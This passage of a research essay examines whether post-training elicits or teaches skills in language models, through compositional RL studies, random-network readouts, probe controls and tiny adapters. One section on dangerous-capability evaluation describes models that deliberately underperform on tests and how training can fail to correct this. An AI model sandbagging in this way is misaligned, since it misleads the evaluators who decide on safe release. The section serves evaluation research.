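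*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared practice on single and combined tasks. The tasks involved changing lists and other data structures. A single task might be to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might be to make that insertion, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

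Reinforcement learning on single tasks usually improved the model's scores on them but did little for combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved both. The two models got the same number of training steps, but the one trained on combined tasks got more practice, since every combined task includes several single ones. Still, lack of practice can't explain the largest difference, which was on a task that required working out several branches and then merging them. All the models did nearly perfectly on the single steps, but the one trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the combined task as the problems got longer.

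Occasional slips that add up over many steps explain some of this, but He and colleagues show that rare inputs can make things much worse. If ε is the model's error rate on single tasks, its chance of failing a combined task is at most

C × ε

where C measures how much more often some kind of step comes up in a combined task than in a single one. Suppose that one kind of input appears in one single task out of 1,000, but once in every combined task. C is then at least 1,000. A model that fails on only this input has an error rate of 0.1% on single tasks and fails every combined task. An evaluator who tested its skills one by one would conclude that it had nearly mastered them.

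Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found something similar with string functions. When they left a function out of reinforcement learning, the model was weaker at combining it with others. Later practice on combinations that used the function repaired this weakness, but practice on the function alone did not.

The problems in *OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), are harder because the model has to discover how to combine its skills. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, solving polynomial equations. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Reinforcement learning greatly improved both practised skills in most pairings, but the improvement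 rarely carried over to problems that needed both.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to find combinations that the prompt doesn't name. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used it to train models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, but left out all puzzles whose solutions had the form A/B + C or extended it. Before this training, the model sometimes wrote expressions of this form, but they very rarely solved the puzzle, even when it had 512 times as many attempts as in training. Afterwards, it used the form correctly. Unlike the model in *OMEGA*, it had practised many other combinations of the same four operations.

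### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how often a model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. Yuan and colleagues had the model attempt each training problem 16 times and ignored problems where all attempts succeeded or all failed. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer falls quickly as problems get harder.

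| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 42% |
| 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% |

The two upper rows correspond to starting scores that Shin and colleagues measured. Qwen3.5-2B began at 3.3% on programs that combined three Python functions, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 54.3% without any special preparation. Their small network began at 0.2% on four string functions and 0% on five. The models and tasks also differ, so starting success may not be the only reason for the difference in results, but a starting score of 0% is enough to explain why the network made no progress on five functions.

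It may also explain the tension that Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the easiest combinations, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of at least three. Their model might also have learned to combine problems by reinforcement learning alone if it had started with chains of two. But Qu's experiment suggests that even this might not work reliably, since reinforcement learning improved only one of her three models, the one that had occasionally solved a training problem.

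A model can learn to solve the hardest problems even if it never solves them before training. In the invented grammar, the pretrained model failed at the two hardest levels in all 1,024 tries, yet it found solutions after reinforcement learning. Training probably built on success with easier words until the model had the shortcuts that the harder words required. Testing the pretrained model on the hardest problems alone would therefore have been a poor way to predict what training could achieve.

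The models also differed in their earlier training on combination, though all had some. Llama's training data included computer code, and the small grammar model's included long chains of steps. Even the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave no chains of problems had trained on problems with two to five operations, each applied to the result of the last. It could already combine operations, but not whole problems. "Learning to combine" therefore refers to a different step in each experiment, so it's not surprising that some steps need more preparation than others.

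Finally, the studies define success differently. Yuan and colleagues ask whether a model can solve problems that it couldn't solve before, even in a thousand tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues ask whether it can do so within a length limit that rules out the ordinary method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ask whether the model uses a method that was absent from the earlier examples. Their model learned to handle chains of three to five problems after seeing only chains of two, which they call an improvement of an existing strategy. But when Llama went from combining two functions to combining three and four, Yuan and colleagues called it evidence of a new skill.

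### What the numbers leave open

Two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether they show learning or elicitation. The one who favors learning can point out that Llama used to ignore nested functions and now works through them, including functions it never combined in training. It also solves problems it could almost never solve before. Yuan and colleagues say a model has a new skill when it combines abilities it already had into a strategy that solves problems it couldn't solve before, and by that definition Llama has learned one.

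Defenders of the elicitation view reply that the conclusion is built into the definition, which counts a combination of old abilities as new. Llama could already compute every function and had been trained on a lot of code with nested calls. Reinforcement learning gave it no demonstrations of how to combine two functions, only a signal for whether each answer was right. The small network that Shin and colleagues trained even generated its own training examples, one function at a time. On this view, training made the models use abilities they already had.

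Evidence on whether the original Llama could handle nested functions before the first stage could change some of this. If it could, people who argue that the model learned a new skill would have to give up that example. If it couldn't, people who argue for elicitation could no longer rely on the code in its training data.

In the invented grammar experiment, the researchers know everything the model saw. It had seen the rules that turn bae into de and de into a, but never the shortcut bae → a. Those who call the result elicitation say that the shortcut follows from rules the model already knew, while those who call it learning say that the model had to build it. Both sides agree about what was in the pretraining text, how often the model used the shortcut before and after training, and which problems it could then solve. They disagree only about whether having the two rules already counts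 as having the shortcut.

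## How much of a result belongs to the readout and how much to the model

Anyone who says that a model with the two rules already had the shortcut must decide how much help the model may get in using what it has. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave a network with random weights a great deal of help by training only how it encodes inputs and decodes outputs. It then added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, and they conclude that the network could add before any training.

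### An untrained network that can add

The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds a second list that marks the token's position. Its main layers process these lists, and an output layer converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and the output layer but left the two main layers at their random starting values. For ten-digit addition, they trained 104,448 parameters and kept about 25.2 million fixed.

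The network also scored 100% on addition modulo 199, in which totals start again from 0 at 199, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 150 + 60 gives 11. (Zhong and Andreas list 203,776 trained parameters for this task, but that figure fits a modulus of 97. With 199 numbers to encode, it should be about 413,000.)

Training never changed the main layers, so they could already compute anything they compute after training. Zhong and Andreas therefore say that the random network already performs the task "up to a choice of encoding scheme", and that training only has to find the right encoding.

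A memorisation test supports them. They invented an arbitrary answer for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained two smaller networks to memorise the answers. A fully trained network learned 80.5% of them, and one with random main layers learned 4.5%. The second network had fewer parameters to train, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained network. At 0.41 bits per parameter, the parameters trained for ten-digit addition could store only about 1,300 answers of the roughly 8 × 10^19 possible sums, so the network can't be looking the answers up.

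But the trained parameters do part of the computation as well as renaming the numbers. In modular addition, training arranged the embeddings in circles, where adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer and left the embeddings random, the network got 47.9% of its training sums right but only 0.4% of new ones, which is no better than guessing.

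The random layers also have limits. Zhong and Andreas used the same method to make random networks imitate other small transformers, and the errors rose sharply as the width of the imitated networks grew from 12 to 32. On children's stories, a network with random layers and about ten million trained parameters did roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

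Without the main layers, the output layer would receive only the second number in each modular sum, and accuracy would fall to chance. Accuracy would also be at chance if we kept the main layers but left everything else untrained. The network reaches 100% only with both parts, so whichever we add second seems to account for the whole improvement. We therefore can't divide the score between them, but we can measure how it changes when we keep one part fixed and change the other.

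### The waterfall that plays chess

Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave versions of a long-debated argument that a rock or a waterfall can count as computing anything. For example, we could label each of a million possible starting states of a waterfall with a different chess position. The laws of physics turn each starting state into a different final state, which we could label with the best move in that position. The waterfall plays perfect chess under these labels. Defenders of the argument conclude that what a system computes is always relative to an observer.

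Scott Aaronson replies in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* by imagining someone who wants chess moves from the waterfall. She needs a fast way to turn a position into a starting state and a final state into a move. Any such method would almost certainly find the move itself and make no real use of the water. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. A chess computer is different because its user would find the moves much harder to work out without it. We can therefore test whether a system really computes something by checking whether it makes the task easier.

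Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they compare two problems by translating one into the other. The translator corresponds to our readout. If it can solve the first problem alone, it doesn't need the second, and we learn nothing from the comparison. Theorists therefore allow only translators that are too weak to solve the first problem on their own.

The random transformer meets this requirement. Its embeddings form a look-up table that handles each token separately, so only the main layers can combine two numbers. The code also works for new questions, since training on about ten million sums produced a code that works for nearly all of the 8 × 10^19 possible sums. To label the waterfall, by contrast, we would have to know the best move in every position.

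But the random transformer doesn't make addition any easier. A computer can add two numbers with an instruction a few characters long, while the trained parameters take up about 1.7 million bits at 16 bits each. The random layers do part of the computation, but they contribute almost nothing when measured by program length, since a short program can generate them. An evaluator looking for dangerous skills should care most about comparing the model with no model, because that shows whether the model makes the task easier.

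This case is awkward for the view that a skill is either in a model or not. If the random layers contain addition, a network can have the skill without any training on numbers, and finding it in a pretrained model doesn't show that pretraining put it there. If they don't, having a skill requires more than main layers that produce the right answers when given the right code.

### Random labels as a control

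The same problem arises with probes. When a probe succeeds, the model may represent the information, or the probe may have "just learned the task", as Hewitt and Liang (2019) put it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech.

For comparison, Hewitt and Liang invented a task whose answers ELMo couldn't have learned. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the invented one.

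| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly improves its score on the real task but lets it memorise most of the random tags. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

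They also replaced ELMo's later layers with an untrained network, keeping its word embeddings. A linear probe still identified 96.3% of the parts of speech, so most of the 97.2% didn't depend on training those layers. Training mattered more when the probe had to find which other word each word depends on grammatically, where it scored 79.9% with the untrained network and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer.

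In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. On common measures of quality, features from transformers with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained ones. The trained models' features seemed more abstract in later layers, but the usual scores didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running such methods on random networks too.

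Random labels and random weights guard against different mistakes. Random labels test how much a readout can memorise. The readout that Zhong and Andreas used does very well by this standard, since it gets 100% on addition but only 4.5% on arbitrary pairs. An evaluator who applied it to a pretrained model and ran only this control might conclude that the model had learned to add in pretraining. She would need to try the readout on a random network to find out that it works just as well without pretraining.

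In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that asking whether the model encodes something or the probe learns it poses a false dichotomy. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so by Shannon's measure the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. On this account, a probe that learns the task has learned to extract information the activations already contained, and researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is largely how people learn words.

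Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from BERT, a language model, with fixed embeddings that ignore a word's context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on grammatical relations, but never by more than 12%. They conclude that researchers should define how easy information is to extract, as the measure of usable information does. A model can still make information easier to extract, so their argument leaves open how much of the extraction the model does and how much it leaves to the probe.

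*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. It replaced the separate predictor with a prompt to the model itself, which scored about 74% on random tags. This score made prompting look like the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite. A readout that runs through a language model can use the model's own ability to learn new associations.

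*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a probe's accuracy means something only in comparison with a stated control, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. The right control depends on which shortcut the probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position so that a control probe could use only position, and all 50 real probes outperformed the control.

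Other researchers find random labels less useful. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its letter-counting probes don't need them, because none of the test words appeared in the probes' training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked models through pretraining and found that scores on random labels barely changed, so for many tasks, subtracting those scores only shifted the whole curve up or down.

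### Rewards from a coin toss

Training runs are readouts too, but rewarding correct answers can teach a model the task that the run was supposed to test. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoid this by assigning rewards at random, so the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

Researchers took copies of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, and tested them on arithmetic word problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct rewards nor random ones helped. At the end of pretraining, the model started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. After a little more training on more carefully chosen text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0%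 and 77.5%.

In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%.

This is strong evidence of elicitation, because training supplied neither maths problems nor correct answers. Picking the best run does use correct answers, but choosing one run out of 32 provides at most 5 bits of information. It is less clear what training elicited, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have found a more reliable way of generating answers it could already produce.

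If random rewards fail, we can conclude much less. Across 12 copies of the model from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The copy from the end of pretraining hardly responded to random rewards but improved greatly with correct ones. Correct rewards may have taught it the task, or they may just have been better at bringing out a skill it already had.

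Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the best average score it can reach with specified training methods and a specified budget. Two copies of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The copies differ in a way that their starting scores don't show, but we can describe the difference only by naming the training they received. We would expect this if knowledge is relative to the readout.

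### Fine-tuning as a linear readout

Another way to divide the work is to treat fine-tuning as a probe. Let f(x;θ) be the model's output for input x, for example its score for the word "great" after a film review. If training changes the weights from θ₀ by a small amount Δθ, then

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change for a tiny change in each weight. The pretrained model fixes this list for every input before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then sets only Δθ, which contains a coefficient for each entry in the list, just as training a linear probe sets a coefficient for each activation.

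The approximation can fail if the weights move too far. Take a model with three weights that computes

f(x) = ax + bcx²

and starts with b = c = 0.01. Raising both b and c to 1 increases the coefficient of x² from 0.0001 to 1. The linear approximation predicts only about 0.02, because it doesn't account for the way each weight increases the effect of the other.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested when the linear approximation works for a real model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They also trained a separate predictor that could use only the pretrained model's gradients. On 12 tasks, this predictor consistently did about as well as fine-tuning. On eight of those, fine-tuning was also approximately linear by their criteria, meaning that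 the linear approximation captured at least half of the improvement and the gradients stayed roughly the same.

The prompt made a large difference. To classify film reviews, the model had to choose between words like "great" and "terrible", which resembles the task it was pretrained on. With 16 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 89.0% and the gradient predictor 88.3%. When the model had to classify questions by the type of answer they called for, the prompt was just a colon, and fine-tuning scored 80.3% and the gradient predictor 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, fine-tuning a very wide network becomes linear if the pretrained network can already nearly solve the task with a suitable prompt.

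Linearity is a poor way to separate elicitation from learning in fine-tuning. Researchers first developed the mathematics of linear training for infinitely wide networks with random weights, whose gradients stay fixed throughout training. Such a network can learn a task from scratch while training stays linear. A linear readout can also be powerful. RoBERTa-base has over a hundred million weights, and a predictor with that many features can fit almost any labels on a few dozen examples. With 32 film reviews, the labels limit the readout because they carry at most 32 bits.

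A failure of linearity also doesn't show that the model learned something new. When Malladi and colleagues trained the model to sort news by topic, the gradient predictor did well, so the pretrained gradients were good enough for the task. Fine-tuning with one common method still wasn't linear, probably because it worked best with large steps. In the example with three weights, training also strengthened a faint x² term that the model already had. Whether that counts as learning is a question of degree. The experiments covered one model and short classification tasks, so they provide little evidence about training a model to write long solutions.

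### What a very small readout proves

We can also limit a nonlinear readout by training very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

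Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance on school mathematics with an adapter of 13 trained numbers, which holds only 208 bits. They also tested similar adapters on a wider set of tests, including competition problems. The table gives average scores across six mathematics tests, including the school mathematics test.

| Model | Before training | With a tiny adapter | With all weights trained | Share of the gain |
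|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (16 trained numbers) | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (13 trained numbers) | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |

The readout is about the same size in both rows, but it recovers more than twice as much of the gain in the larger model, so the difference probably comes from the model.

A readout this small can't memorise much. Imagine giving 7,500 questions random yes-or-no labels. Any one setting of the 13 numbers would get about half of them right. There are at most 2^208 settings, and by a standard bound the chance that even one of them gets more than 60% right is at most

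2^208 × e^(−2 × 7,500 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.003

The adapter would therefore pass a random-label control, so there is no need to run one. By contrast, Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer could memorise most of its random tags.

But passing this control doesn't show that the model acquired the skill in pretraining. The network's design could account for part of the result, so we would also need to test the same adapter on a network with random weights. The adapter would almost certainly fail at school mathematics there, since much larger programs failed when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried them on random weights. The result is harder to predict for a simple task such as checking whether brackets match.

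A small readout could also bring out remembered answers instead of a skill. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. To rule this out, we would need to test the models on problems first written after they were trained.

Even if the model already had all the component skills, 208 bits are more than enough for the readout to select a combination that the model had never used. Someone who counts new combinations as new skills can therefore still say that the model learned something.

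The size of the readout researchers find also depends on how they train it. Morris and colleagues report that training on written solutions needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. They suggest this is because a model trained on written solutions has to imitate every detail, including those that don't affect whether the answer is right. An evaluator who tried only written solutions would therefore greatly overestimate how much training had to add to the model.

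## What question a test can answer

When an evaluator reports that training elicited a skill, she should also say which readouts she tried, how much she spent on them, what score she was aiming for and what she compared the model with. With those details, her claim becomes the answer to a question that an experiment can address:

Does some readout in class R bring model M to a score of δ on task T within budget B, when no readout in R does so for a control model C within the same budget?

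Fixing each term in advance prevents a particular mistake.

| Term | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model M | Crediting a pretrained model with something that later training added |
| Task T | Changing the questions or the marking after seeing the results |
| Target δ | Switching between a useful score and a near-perfect one in mid-argument |
| Readouts R | Calling a skill absent because one kind of prompt failed |
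| Budget B | Counting behaviour that nobody could ever sample often enough to see |
| Control C | Crediting the model with something the readout could teach any network |

The control also works for prompts that contain a French-English dictionary, so no one has to decide whether such prompts are reasonable. The evaluator gives the same prompt to a model that has never seen French. If that model also reaches the target by looking up the words, the answer to her question is no.

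The question a test answers depends on the control. Comparing against a model with random weights shows whether pretraining mattered at all, comparing against one pretrained on the same text minus the French shows whether the French mattered, and comparing against an older public model shows what a new release would add.

### What success and failure prove

One success is enough to answer the part of the question about M. If a prompt brings M to the target, a working readout exists, even if later attempts fail. But the evaluator has to confirm the score on questions she didn't use to find the prompt. Suppose she tries 200 prompts on a test of 100 questions, and each prompt would get 50% right in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best one will typically score about 64% by luck.

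The part about C is harder to establish because it covers every readout in R. A hundred readouts could fail on C and another could still work. She can be certain only if R is small enough to test every readout or if someone proves that none can work. Otherwise a "yes" is provisional, and it is weak evidence if she spent a month tuning the training for M and only an afternoon on C.

Let b_M be the smallest budget at which any readout in R brings M to the target, and b_C the smallest for the control. The answer is yes when

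b_M ≤ B < b_C

A test can distinguish a model that once had a skill from a control that never did only within a certain range of retraining. Below this range neither model reaches the target, and above it both do. In the experiment with children's stories, only the model that had once written plot twists used them in more than half of its stories after 30 steps of retraining, but after 3,000 steps the control did too. For that way of training and a target of 50%, having had the skill before affected whether the model reached the target at 30 steps but not at 3,000.

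In practice, nobody knows b_M or b_C. As with program length, the shortest readout an evaluator has found gives only an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't limit the true saving from pretraining in either direction. Suppose she gets M to the target with 4,000 bits and the control with a million, a difference of 996,000 bits. A better search might find a 1,000-bit program for the control, which would lower the estimated saving, or a 10-bit one for M, which would raise it.

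A test's answer also depends on the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that the minimum program length needed to reach a score never falls as the score rises, since a program that scores 80% also meets a target of 60%. With a program of 3,992 bits, they raised the pretrained Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This shows that 4,000 bits are enough to reach a target of 30, but not whether they are enough to reach 40. A "yes" at one target may also not hold at a lower one, because the control may be able to reach the lower target.

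### The dispute over the output layer

Leaving these terms unstated has led to a disagreement about school mathematics. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only a base model's output layer, a single matrix, so that the model's next-token probabilities would match those of its chat or instruction-following version. They left the layers that relate words to one another unchanged, so they call whatever the base model gains this way superficial.

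The table gives scores on school mathematics.

| Model | Base | New output layer | Chat or instruct version | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

The new output layer was enough for safety in three of the four models. LLaMA2-7B, for example, had given answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 66% of dangerous requests, and the new layer reduced this to zero, matching the chat version. A gap remained in mathematics. When asked for the total price of some pastries, the base model with the new layer set out the steps properly and got 204, 160 and 330 dollars for the three kinds, but added them up to 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on something deeper than style.

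Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo3-7B, but it produced neither short programs nor high scores in mathematics. Other programs were short and did much better, including the 4,358-bit one for the larger Olmo3-32B. The researchers see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a change to the output layer can bring out.

Chen and colleagues limited where the change could be, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how many bits it required. These limits are nearly unrelated. LLaMA2-7B's output matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, which take about 2 billion bits to store at 16 bits each, or nearly half a million times 4,358 bits. A short prompt adds very few bits but affects what every layer computes. Improving at mathematics could therefore require changes throughout the model's processing but very little information.

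The two groups tested only one question in common, and both found that training the output layer alone doesn't produce the best available mathematics scores. But Chen and colleagues trained it only to imitate the finished model, using about 1,000 mathematics questions. Another training method might get LLaMA2-7B above 14.0%, so the shares in the table are lower limits.

The results for Olmo3 do not show that a short program would have worked on LLaMA2-7B. Chen and colleagues got 4.9% on that model with a general-purpose prompt and 5.8% by fine-tuning it on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA*. Neither the prompt nor the examples were designed for mathematics, so a better prompt might exist, but the output layer did best of the three methods they tried.

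Restricting changes to the output layer provides information that program length doesn't. If replacing only the output layer stops a model from giving harmful answers to new requests, the earlier layers must already have been producing the information needed to tell those requests apart. A short prompt with the same effect wouldn't show this, because it might have changed what those layers produced.

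### What an outsider would have to spend

Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should ask what an outsider would need to reach δ. R then contains whatever outsiders could do, B is their money, time and skill, and C is the best tool they already have. If fifty examples and a rented computer are enough to make the new model useful for building a weapon, but not enough to do the same for older models, the release is dangerous whether the examples taught the skill or elicited it.

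The most useful tests for an evaluator copy what outsiders would do with prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If a probe finds chemical knowledge in the model's activations, she has a reason to look harder, but an outsider needs the model to write that knowledge down. If her team can reach the target for $500, that is enough to show that others with the same skills can too. A failure is harder to interpret.

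Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability is good evidence that the risk is low. If the danger comes from people, an evaluator can compare her team with those who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too. But this comparison holds only for the methods available at the time. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve. Once the weights are public, it would need a team as capable as everyone who will ever work on them.

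The danger may also come from the model itself, if it does worse in tests than it would in use. Fine-tuning then gives a trustworthy upper bound on its ability only if a model that holds back on the test also holds back during training, the training penalises this, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

Redwood Research gives examples of how each condition can fail. If a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, training won't correct a model that holds back only on one of the test tasks. If human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, the model can hold back without getting a lower score. A model trained to imitate demonstrations written by people may do worse than it would using methods that suit it better. Training on only a handful of demonstrations may also not change the model's behaviour enough.

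Developers can check a training method on models they have deliberately made to underperform, such as password-locked ones. This shows whether the method recovers a skill they already know about, but not whether it would recover one that nobody has ever seen the model use.

Someone judging whether a model is dangerous still needs the plain distinction between eliciting and learning when she can't reverse her decision, because she can't test methods that nobody has invented yet. If the weights already contain the skill, a later, easier method may bring it out. If they don't, every future method will have to supply what is missing, and people could supply it to an older model as well. She would therefore like to know a property of the weights that holds for any readout. Deeb and Roger's definition provides one for some facts, but nobody has one for skills.

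### Whether the same labels would teach a student without pretraining

A student with no relevant knowledge can outperform its weak teacher, although researchers often take outperforming the teacher as a sign of elicitation.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on records of online chess games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move they assigned the highest probability.

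Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. The trained models were in effect taking a majority vote among the players, which works as long as the players make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the games.

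A student can even outperform a single teacher whose mistakes are consistent. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a very wide network with random features and no pretraining. It learns only from the labels of a narrower network. The student learns some patterns faster than others, and after training for a time t it has picked up a fraction

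1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern in the labels, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose ψ is 1 for the correct pattern and 0.01 for the teacher's mistakes. At t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the correct pattern and only 4.9% of the mistakes. At t = 500 it has learned 99.3% of the mistakes too.

If training stops at the right time, the student's error can be as small as roughly the square of the teacher's. For example, if a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.0001. The result depends on a statistical assumption that the paper's simulations support. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a similar effect in another kind of network, where the student's test error falls almost to zero but returns to about the teacher's level if training goes on too long.

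A researcher who wants evidence of elicitation therefore has to ask whether the same labels would teach a student that lacks the pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to running this test in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took two models with about seven billion parameters each and used copies saved during pretraining, 154 from one model and 317 from the other. They trained each copy on a much smaller model's labels to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

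The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of the 154, failed to beat the teacher. Later copies beat it, and their scores eventually levelled off. So the student's success in this setting depended on pretraining, and what let the chess players succeed was not enough by itself.

The test is less decisive than it looks because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear predictor on top of each copy and kept the copy's weights fixed. A student with hardly any pretraining therefore could not develop better features, as it could have if they had fine-tuned the whole model. They also report that copies whose activations were easier to read with a linear probe made better students, which is unsurprising since they trained only a linear predictor.

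An early copy also can barely process English, so it lacks much more than a sense of which replies people prefer. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining helped, but pretraining may have given the student only general language skills, and the labels may then have taught it what people prefer. A better control would be a model pretrained on the same amount of text with all discussion of good and bad answers removed. That would be expensive and hard to do thoroughly, but it would test more directly whether the student learned people's preferences during pretraining.

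Even a good control won't always give a simple answer. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a theory in which the teacher supplies a specialised skill and the student brings harder skills from pretraining that the teacher could not have taught it. The result is worse if either is missing, so the labels both teach and elicit.

A researcher comparing training methods needs only the control. She needs the distinction between eliciting knowledge and learning new skills when she wants to rely on answers that nobody can check. She can't run the test then, because she can't measure the score. Her confidence has to come from believing that the model already represents the truth and that the labels only got the model to report it.

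### Which mechanism changed

A scientist who studies training wants to know what happened inside the model, which she can't learn from scores alone. If reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on ordinary written solutions, the improvement may come from the reward or simply from a better set of attempts. To help separate these explanations, Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on attempts that the same checker has approved.

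A researcher who wants to know whether training elicited a skill or taught it learns most from intervening on the model itself. She can delete a few neurons to see whether an old skill returns, or add a direction to the base model's activations to see whether a new one appears. Small models whose training text she controls are also especially useful, because she can check what a model had seen before it changed. These tests are of little use to someone judging whether a model is dangerous, who has to assess one large model and may never see its training text.

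Mathematical models go further, because they have to specify what the student knows at the start. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) considers a task that depends on a single direction in a space with d dimensions. From pretraining, the student knows that the direction lies within a smaller space of s dimensions, but not where. The student then trains on examples drawn almost entirely from the smaller space and labeled by a weak teacher.

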